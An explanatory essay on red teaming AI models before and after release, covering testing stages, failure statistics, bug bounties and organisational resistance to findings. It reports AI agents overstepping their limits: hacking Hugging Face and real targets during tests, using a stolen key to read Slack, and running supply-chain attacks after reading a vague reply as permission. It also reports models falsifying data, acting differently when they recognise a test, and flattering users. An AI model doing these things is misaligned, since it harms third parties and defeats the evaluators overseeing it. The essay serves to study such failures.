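# Adversarial testing of AI models before and after release, and its effects inside the companies that build them

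## What adversarial testing is and how a model reaches release

Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make an AI model, or a product built on one, fail or cause harm, in order to learn how it can fail. The industry usually calls this red teaming, and calls the group of people who do it a red team. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), an interview study with 17 practitioners in China, describes the method as "deliberately provoking failures" through hostile inputs. A tester might get a chatbot to give instructions it should refuse to give, or to reveal a stranger's address. An agent, which is a model that can run programs and use the internet on its own, can also fail through its actions, such as deleting files that nobody asked it to touch. A finding is a failure that testers report, together with the evidence for it.

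Developers try to prevent such failures by training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering what users type and what the model returns, and monitoring accounts. The people who build and repair these safeguards are the blue team. Red teams can attack a model before the public or any customer can use it, which is pre-release testing, or once people are using it, which is post-deployment testing. Before launch, the developer can still fix a fault or hold the model back. If a fault is found only after launch, people already rely on the model and the fault may have hurt some of them.

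### Benchmarks, user trials and audits

Suppose a public library puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about opening hours and renew loans. The library has instructed the chatbot never to tell one borrower what another has taken out.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The developer might ask the chatbot 500 questions about opening hours and loan periods and count the right answers. In a user trial, 200 library members use the chatbot for their own purposes for two weeks, and the library looks at how often they gave up and phoned the desk. An audit checks a claim against records or a standard. If the library promises to delete chat logs after thirty days, an outside examiner checks whether the old logs are gone. An adversarial tester tries to make the chatbot do something it shouldn't, such as reveal another member's reservations. She says that she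 shares a card with her husband and asks which book he has reserved for her birthday. When the chatbot refuses, she asks whether she would be wasting her money if she bought a certain novel herself, because a yes would suggest that he has reserved it.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* contrasts benchmarking, which gives quantitative and easily repeated measurements, with red teaming, which examines a system as an adversary would. The advantage of red teaming is that the tester can change approach after every reply. Kumari points out in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that a model may answer properly at first but comply once a user has shifted the context or reframed the request several times. A test made of single questions will miss this. But an adversarial test that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the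 model may be sound or the tester may have run out of ideas.

In practice, the methods build on one another. Red teams keep the attacks that worked and rerun them on each new version, so the attacks become a kind of benchmark. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), the company first runs automated evaluations to see whether a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability, then uses red teaming by human experts as further evidence of whether it has.

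### Origins

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a Prussian tabletop war game created in 1812 by Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son, in which blue pieces stood for the Prussian forces and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, used the same colours in its Cold War simulations, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency formed red teams to probe the security of classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired groups of experts known as "tiger teams" to do similar work on their own networks. AI companies quickly adopted the practice from computer security. Less than a year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Majumdar and colleagues think the practice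 has lost part of its original purpose, because red teams once challenged a plan as part of deciding whether to go ahead with it, whereas many AI companies attack systems they have already built. Majumdar and colleagues would start red teaming when a system is first conceived, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue until the system is retired.

### From training to general release

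A language model first learns from a very large body of text. Its developers then fine-tune it on examples of good responses and train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. During training, the developers save copies of the model called checkpoints. Pre-release testers often work on a checkpoint, and further training may change the model after they finish. Their findings then apply to the released model only to the extent that it resembles the checkpoint they tested.

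The later stages of GPT-6 Astra's path to release on 3 September 2026 were unusually well documented, mainly because OpenAI repeatedly paused work. In July, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, and resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

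The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model, often before release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" among the company's measures for Astra and similar models. Alignment here means that a model behaves as its developers intend and stays within the limits they set.

In parallel safety tests, OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a hardened browser, and the model found unknown flaws and combined them into a working break-in. Based on this and other evidence, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", the cybersecurity level at which its rules require safeguards during development as well as before release. Testers also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with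 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses classifiers and account-level detection to catch requests that the model doesn't refuse.

Access then widened in stages. OpenAI planned to give the advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of alpha testers and then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue, while the general release went ahead with tighter restrictions. An update usually follows, and each update starts the cycle again. Astra's cycle stopped at the update stage, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests.

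These stages overlap. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they typically call for evaluations during training and both before and after deployment.

### OpenAI's review sequence

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest public description of the checks on an ordinary update. The company wrote it after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, for flattering users. A test or finding is launch-blocking if it stops a release until someone resolves it or formally waives it. In May 2025, the four kinds of check differed greatly in whether they could block a launch.

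| Check | What OpenAI did | Power over a launch in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Ran the candidate on fixed datasets for mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Evidence for the decision, with no stated power to block |
| Expert spot checks | Had experienced model designers talk with the candidate at length and judge how it felt to use | Advice, which the company could overrule |
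| Safety evaluations | Tested for misuse and for answers on subjects such as suicide and health; for frontier models, added tests for severe risks and red teaming by insiders and outsiders | Blocking, mostly for direct harms by a malicious user; tests for hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress |
| Small A/B tests | Gave the candidate to a small number of users and compared ratings, preferences and usage | Evidence for the decision, with no stated power to block |

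Red teaming was thus part of the one formal gate, but OpenAI reserved it for frontier models, the most capable of their time, and for risky new product features, so a routine update could reach the public without it. The A/B test is also an odd last item in a list of checks "before deployment", because its participants are ordinary users and the candidate is therefore already in use outside the company, if only by a few people.

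In the same post, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also planned, in some cases, an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try a model and give feedback before launch.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a newer sequence, in which a frontier model passes through research, internal deployment and external deployment, and needs a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, the model runs in sandboxes (sealed computing environments) without live internet access, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models look for a way out. During internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. The model can then reach the wider internet, the company's Slack messages and its code, according to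 ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary, and OpenAI relies more on alignment and live monitoring.

The 2025 list was about whether users should get an update, while the 2026 stages include an earlier decision about whether employees should get the model. By then, OpenAI had seen failures in limited internal use that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, which it reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In August the company also began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be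 a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and does not claim to have reached it.

The 2025 checks deal with frequent updates to a chatbot, while the 2026 stages deal with moving a frontier model out of the laboratory. The 2026 stages are therefore not simply a replacement, and a company could well run both. Both lists are OpenAI's own accounts of its procedures, so they are better evidence of what it intends than of what happens under the pressure of a launch date.

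### What counts as a release

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, and notes that it comes in many types and degrees. The word "release" covers a similar range, and the kind of release determines how much a company can still undo.

The narrowest form of release is access for selected customers. In June 2026 OpenAI planned to give GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, at the US government's request, according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026). The company had earlier limited a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security teams. With so few users, a developer knows who has the model and can revoke each user's access individually. Public access, as with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, brings in people the developer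 does not know and uses it did not plan for, though the model still runs on computers the company controls.

An update to a model already in service is also a release, though users may not notice it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after its launch. It did not announce the one that made the model flatter users in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and it concluded afterwards that there is no such thing as a small launch. Updates still tend to get less scrutiny than new models. The *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for "lighter-touch" evaluations when OpenAI releases an updated version. A company can reverse an update by rolling back to an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours for GPT-4o.

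A developer cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it behaves, once it has published them. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines, retrain it and strip out its refusals, and the developer can take down only its own copy. Testing before release therefore has to cover what others could turn the model into, as well as the version the company plans to publish. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model with open weights, OpenAI retrained it as a malicious user might, to see how dangerous it could become in biology and hacking.

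### Who takes part

The red teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed included employees of AI companies, outsourced testers, engineers who did red teaming among other duties, academic researchers and a specialist in crisis management. Red teams report their findings to model developers, who train the model and can retrain it, and to product managers, who are responsible for the product and its launch. These groups can disagree in good faith about whether a finding is serious enough to justify a delay.

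Executives settle such disagreements. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Leaders may also release a model with a fault they know about. When a named person records that decision, it is called a risk acceptance, and others can later see who judged the risk tolerable and why.

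A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. Reviewing claims need not involve attacking a model. For gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outside assessors to examine its methods and results, because repeating the retraining would have taken too many resources. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each one studies. Apollo Research examines whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR studies the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, Transluce assesses the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire examines the internal workings of models during training. Most of this work concerns models in training or in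 internal use, well before a launch decision.

Governments test models and study their risks through specialised institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. They can also intervene in a model's release. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* describes a process in which officials would approve customers for the GPT-5.6 preview one at a time. If it worked as reported, a government agency had a direct say in who could use the preview.

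## What can be found before release and what only after it

Testers attacking a model before release and users attacking it afterward are usually attacking different things under different conditions, so they find different failures.

Before release, testers often work on a checkpoint, or on the model without the product around it. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and OpenAI's own jailbreak tests attacked the main model without the classifiers that guard it in production. OpenAI acknowledges that such tests measure only one layer of its defences. After release, an attacker faces all the layers at once, plus whatever the customer has added, such as extra instructions or a database connection. Majumdar and colleagues criticise AI red teams for concentrating on the model and neglecting how it behaves inside an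 application, where it interacts with other software and real people. A customer can test some of this before its own launch. The library, for example, could attack its chatbot with the loan records already connected. The model's developer couldn't run that test, because it doesn't know how the library has set up the chatbot.

Pre-release testers tend to have better access. Apollo had Astra for three days, and for two of them it could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It had no such access to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra's reasoning with that of the older GPT-5.5. Testers may also work with the safeguards off. In one such test, according to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disabled the cyber classifiers to measure the model's underlying capability. Such a test shows what a model can do, or tends to do, if the other protections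 fail, but not whether an ordinary attacker would get that far. Finding that out requires attacking the product with its safeguards on, which is the only version most outsiders ever get.

Professional testers can be very good. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how AISI's red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. But there are few such testers, and they tend to be alike. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing happens in English, and that most employees who do it know little about law, ethics or other cultures. After release, anyone can attack the model, including criminals with money at stake and teenagers with spare time, and they can share what works.

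Most users make ordinary requests rather than attacks, but these requests also test the model, in far greater number and variety than any red team could manage. For example, a user might ask for a child-friendly summary of a divorce settlement written in Welsh. Testers can prepare for many such requests, but not all.

A successful attack in a test environment should hurt nobody, provided the environment is sealed. On 28 July 2026, during a routine test of hacking ability, AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. It disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents under test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. OpenAI counted 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another laboratory's models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned the classifiers off, and the programmer Simon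 Willison called the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given that combination. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also taking part in a test. After release, the model is no longer sealed off, so a successful attack can harm the user or someone who has never used the product.

| | Pre-release testing | Post-deployment testing |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | A checkpoint or bare model, sometimes a near-final product | The finished product, as each customer has set it up |
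| Access | Often with safeguards off, and sometimes with the model's reasoning visible | Usually with safeguards on and the full reasoning hidden |
| Attackers | Employees, contractors, invited specialists and automated attackers | Anyone, including criminals |
| Uses | Thousands of chosen or replayed tasks | Millions of conversations, many of a kind nobody planned for |
| Who suffers when an attack succeeds | Nobody, if the test environment holds | Possibly the user or a third party |
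| Failures it finds best | Dangerous abilities and failures of a known kind | Rare failures, failures that depend on a particular product, and new forms of misuse |

### A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one of every 100,000 conversations on average. Before launch, testers try 10,000 conversations, chosen at random from the kind that users will have. The chance that none of them produces the dangerous answer is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90.5%, so the testers have only about a 9.5% chance of seeing the failure. To have a 95% chance, they would need about 300,000 conversations.

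The company then releases the chatbot, and people have 10 million conversations with it every day. The failure happens about 100 times a day. If the conversations are spread evenly through the day, the first failure will almost certainly happen within an hour of release.

After the testers' 10,000 clean conversations, statisticians would put the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate at 3 in 10,000, because at that rate a run of that length would come out clean only about 5% of the time. When there are no failures, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests. At 10 million conversations a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 3,000 dangerous answers daily. The clean result is good evidence against a higher rate, but the testers couldn't use it to distinguish a chatbot that never fails from one that fails 100 times a day.

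OpenAI ran a much larger test of this kind on Astra. It took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra redo the last turn of each, while another model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor graded Astra's actions and flagged 34 cases (0.063%) at severity level 3 or higher, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. In one case, while investigating duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

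The monitor flagged nothing at level 4, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the same shortcut, zero flags in 54,218 tasks gives an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000. This bound holds only if the monitor misses nothing and future tasks resemble these. These tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, who are probably not much like the public.

Some failures go undiscovered even after release, because somebody has to notice and report them. If one in a hundred affected users complains, 100 dangerous answers a day produce one complaint, mixed in with complaints about everything else. Users also rarely report failures they find pleasant, such as a chatbot praising their business plan too warmly.

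### Directed attacks and failure rates

Testers rarely choose conversations at random. They look where they expect trouble, which can save a lot of work. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers only when someone asks, in a language other than English, about mixing medicines. If one conversation in 1,000 is of this kind, and one in 100 of those goes wrong, the overall failure rate is one in 100,000. A tester who suspects the weakness and tries only such questions has a 95% chance of finding the failure within 300 attempts. Random testing would take about 300,000 attempts to reach the same chance.

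But the tester knows only that about one in 100 of her own questions triggers the failure. To estimate how often users will meet it, she also needs to know how often they ask such questions, and the developer learns that mainly from actual use. OpenAI similarly warns that error rates on its difficult prompts don't represent average use, because it builds those tests around cases that earlier models handled badly.

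Deliberate attacks may have no stable rate to estimate. A jailbreak that one person knows on Monday may be on a public forum by Wednesday, and its share of all conversations then jumps even though the model hasn't changed. An attacker can also try again after failing, so OpenAI scores some of its jailbreak tests by the number of attempts the attacker gets. Astra passes a test with n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

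AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. It also reports vulnerabilities in every system the institute has tested. Effort is a more useful measure here than a failure rate, since everyone expects a determined expert to get through eventually. A company needs to know whether that takes ten minutes or several weeks.

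### When a model recognises a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, but a model that can tell the two apart may behave differently.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni et al., September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against deception before acting. They then tested the models for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. The 26 evaluations included more than 180 environments, chosen to be unlike the training. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

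The researchers couldn't rule out that part of this apparent success came from models recognising the evaluation. The models' chains of thought often mentioned that the situation seemed to be a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common.

The problem has grown since. In Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 50.6% at Astra's maximum setting. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the little time for testing, low rates of misbehaviour gave no substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Astra had appeared to behave much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated research task, for example, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with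 36 of 100 for Sol.

One remedy is to exclude the runs in which the model's reasoning mentions a test. When OpenAI did this with its replayed coding tasks, Astra still received about 57% fewer level-3 flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but the method works only if a model that recognises a test writes that down, and Astra's chain of thought is a poorer guide than its predecessor's. OpenAI found that Astra often writes shorter reasoning that omits the evidence a monitor needs. Astra is also better at following instructions about how to write its reasoning. In chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), it did so 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

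Another remedy is to make tests more realistic, but this is difficult. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it placed an open-source agent in a sealed environment and tried to hide where the agent was. The agent still identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is, since breaking into a fake company harms nobody. But that doesn't safely excuse the behavior, because in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrote that parts of their surroundings were simulated and then acted against real targets.

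Real use largely avoids these difficulties because there is usually no test for the model to recognise. Several models handled the original Codex tasks, and their reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 0.76% of cases. When Astra replayed the same tasks in simulation, the figure was 9.6%.

### The AI Security Institute's results on GPT-6 Astra

Before Astra's release, AISI tested it with the cyber classifiers off, giving it difficult hacking exercises in a simulation and recording whether it attacked anything outside the exercise. The concern was supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips harmful code into software that other people rely on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra often asked for permission first,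 received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval.

AISI published these figures on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began to release the model. OpenAI had included AISI's early findings, with lower numbers, in the system card on launch day, 3 September. In those tests, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI later tested a wider set of scenarios, which may explain the higher figure it published later. But a customer who read only the system card would have got a milder impression of the behaviour than one who read the later figures.

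These rates come from difficult simulated conditions with an important protection missing. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI notes that OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. Its main reservation is that Astra may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. I would still take the comparison between models seriously, because in the same simulation Astra's rate was 29.2% and GPT-5.5's was zero. The problem also extends beyond OpenAI's models. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), AISI reported that most of the models it tested sometimes carried out attacks of this kind in simulation, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so most often.

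AISI also published its later results after a release. On 1 December it announced that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a well-defended imitation of a company network, in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, but the model had been on the market for two weeks when AISI published the results.

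The result has serious limits. The models' safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to it by advising organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The advice came two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra was released.

AISI built its supply-chain test from cases in which models had already attacked real open-source projects. It considers information from past incidents valuable for assessing new models, but says that how to find failures no earlier model has shown is still an open technical question. Pre-release tests therefore depend partly on what people have learned from models already in use.

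### Bug bounties and misuse investigations

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for the flaws they report. Software companies have used bounties for decades, but AI companies had to decide what counts as a bug. When OpenAI opened its programme in 2023, it paid for ordinary security flaws, such as a leak of customer data, and excluded jailbreaks and other problems with the model's output.

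Companies have since offered money for jailbreaks too. Anthropic's experience with a new set of classifiers suggests that a larger crowd can find jailbreaks that a smaller one misses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a protected prototype. Anthropic most wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that works on all the forbidden questions, and none of them did. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a later version to the public for about a week. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic had changed the classifiers in between to refuse fewer harmless questions.

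A bounty programme mainly finds what the company has agreed to pay for, whereas a misuse investigation starts from what attackers have actually done. The company looks for suspicious accounts, reconstructs what their owners were doing and works out how they got past the safeguards. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, believed by Anthropic to be sponsored by the Chinese state, that used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations. The attackers broke the work into innocent-looking pieces and told the model that it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive tests. A red team could have thought of the same trick, and some surely had. The investigation added evidence that real attackers used it and that it worked in a small number of cases, but this evidence came only after organisations had been broken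 into.

Investigations are also limited to the accounts a company can see and the behaviour it thinks to look for. They miss any attacker who stays below the company's threshold for suspicion.

### Independent research and the law

Independent researchers choose their own questions, so they can look for problems that a company hasn't thought of or would prefer not to publicize. They usually work as ordinary customers, under terms of service that often forbid attempts to get around the safeguards. The company can have trouble telling a researcher who is testing a jailbreak from a criminal who is using one.

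In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues argued that the risk of a lawsuit or a suspended account discourages useful work. They asked companies to commit to a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow accepted disclosure rules. They also asked for a technical safe harbour, which would protect those researchers from losing their accounts. This second commitment is important because a suspension ends a project at once, while a lawsuit is unlikely.

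The law gives researchers only patchy protection. In 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main anti-hacking statute for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It also covers only research on security flaws, and it isn't obvious that a study of racial bias or bad medical advice would qualify. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research on AI trustworthiness from the rule against bypassing technical protections. Bug bounties often come with a promise not to sue, but the promise normally covers only work within the bounty's scope, and the ordinary terms apply to everything else.

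Computer security went through a similar dispute and developed routines for reporting flaws privately before publishing them. In September 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre explored how far those routines could work for AI safeguards. One difficulty is that a software company can often patch a particular flaw, whereas a jailbreak may exploit a general tendency of the model that retraining may only weaken. It is therefore hard to say when a researcher can safely publish.

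### The 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. The models had already been released, but the testers' access was closer to what pre-release testers get. Each company used the other's models through an API, and each relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could finish its tests.

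Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini using an automated auditor, a version of its own model Claude that invented unusual situations and played them out with the models over many turns. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's best models or better on most measures. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, including ones about terrorist attacks and drug production, and a simple direct request was usually enough. All the models except o3, including Anthropic's own, showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In some long conversations, models at first urged a simulated user with apparent delusions to get help, but began to encourage the delusions after the user ignored the advice.

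OpenAI (2025) ran its tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided many errors but made them somewhat less useful.

These models had been in public use for weeks or months, and each developer had already tested its own. The exercise added a different set of questions. OpenAI said that some of Anthropic's scenarios covered areas outside OpenAI's usual tests, such as whistleblowing, where a model reports apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. At Anthropic, Bowman and colleagues thought further major surprises unlikely because people had already been using the models for a while. No pre-release test can offer that reassurance,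 though it is weaker for failures that users wouldn't notice or that attackers would keep secret.

Neither company claimed to have measured how often the failures happen in practice. Both designed their scenarios to be difficult, and Anthropic warned that many of its findings wouldn't apply to ChatGPT, which has instructions and filters that the API lacks. By the time the companies published their findings, OpenAI had already launched a newer model, GPT-5, which it said had improved on several of the weaknesses.

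### How many failures get past internal tests

Companies that build products on these models also test them before launch, and many report failures afterwards. In June 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 157 enterprises. Half had shipped an AI agent or feature that passed their internal evaluations and then failed a customer, and a quarter had done so more than once, according to *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap*, a repost of the site's July report (VentureBeat, 2026). Only one in twenty fully trusted automated evaluation. Their most common complaint was that evaluations didn't match what happened in the real world. Two-thirds nevertheless let some changes go live on automated evaluation alone, or were working towards it.

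*How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) reports an October survey in which 42% of respondents who test before release had seen failures that their tests missed, and about half of those failures reached customers. On a simple reading, roughly one company in five had failures that reached customers, compared with one in two in June. Testing is unlikely to have improved so much in four months, and the two surveys probably asked somewhat different questions of different people, so I wouldn't read a trend into them.

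The June sample covered only companies with at least 100 employees, and it was self-selected. People who have had a bad experience with an AI agent may be more likely to answer a survey about agent reliability. Even a random sample of 157 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Most of the respondents were customers of AI developers rather than developers themselves. "Internal evaluations" could mean a serious attempt to break the product or a short list of sample questions.

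The figures also count companies rather than failures, so a company that caught 99 faults before launch and missed one gives the same answer as a company that ran a single test and missed every fault.

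## How timing changes what a finding can do to a launch

When testers report a failure, a developer can repair it, restrict the product, postpone the launch, withdraw a model that is already in use, or carry on as before. One argument for testing before release is that testers then have the most influence over this choice. It has three premises:

1. The developer can still change the product.
2. No customer depends on the product yet.
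3. Refusing to approve a launch is easier than withdrawing a product.

The library's chatbot shows why the argument is attractive. If the tester gets it to reveal her husband's reservation before it goes on the website, the library can disconnect the loan records and open with a chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours, without taking away anything members already use. If the same leak is discovered six months later, the library has to remove a feature that people use to renew their loans. It may also have to write to the members whose records the chatbot revealed.

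The library, though, can remove the faulty part without rebuilding the rest, and it hasn't promised anyone an opening date. AI companies often lack both advantages by the time their testers start work.

### Testers who arrive after the product is built

Ren and colleagues held 15 interviews with red teamers in China, not counting two trials. Eleven participants described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before public release. At either stage the developer can still change the product in principle, but the work required depends on where the fault is. A filter may be enough to stop a chatbot from giving one kind of bad answer, while a fault in how the parts of the system connect may take months to repair.

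One participant worked for an outside firm that tested weather prediction software. His team got in through a back door and found it could pause the sensors linked to the AI system. The team also generated reports of fake weather disasters, which the leadership at first thought might make good social media material. The leaders later became furious and ordered the team to stop. The defenders could not repair the flaw because it lay in the system's architecture.

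An engineer who tested a virtual try-on app for make-up and clothes had a similar experience on a smaller scale. The app's early results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements, which put her team under a lot of pressure. Colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. But it helped her team that Apple could refuse the app, whatever the director thought of the results.

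Ren and colleagues explain such resistance partly by sunk costs, meaning money and work that can't be recovered. A manager who rejects a repair because the company has already spent a year on the design is making a mistake, since the year is gone whatever she decides, but rejecting it because it would take another six months may be reasonable. The two motives are hard to tell apart from outside, and a tester who reports a design flaw a week before launch will probably meet both.

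The pressure can also start before testers have found anything. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the blue team. The participant who described this project also recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of a test, that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another participant's red team was made up of four part-time interns. Testers in this position have to persuade people who outrank them and would have to do the repairs.

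From their interviews, Ren and colleagues describe two other ways an organisation weakens its red team. In the first, which they call inertia, testers who work closely with the developers come to think as they do. One participant said that such testers then look for faults where the developers expect them to look. Another participant's manager told the team to avoid attacks already documented online, assuming the engineers would have fixed them. In the second, which they call "mediocracy", an organisation corrects only the worst faults, usually those a regulator might punish. One expert tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. An engineer at an e-commerce company said that it aimed to be the second least compliant firm in its industry, so that regulators would focus on another firm. At such a company, a finding that no regulator cares about will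 have little effect, whenever testers report it.

Seventeen interviews can show how companies resist findings, but not how often they do. The participants were between 19 and 35 years old, and more than half had worked in red teaming for less than a year. Five were university researchers, who don't usually have to argue with a product director about their findings. Ren and colleagues found participants through social networks and asked them to suggest others, so some may know one another and share complaints. Nearly all of them spoke as testers, so the interviews give little of the leaders' side. For example, the leaders who stopped the weather test might say that the team had already made its point.

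The study's main recommendation is to bring red teams in earlier, before a design becomes expensive to change. The argument for this doesn't depend much on the sample size. If even a few companies resist findings because repairs have become expensive, they would benefit from hearing about faults sooner.

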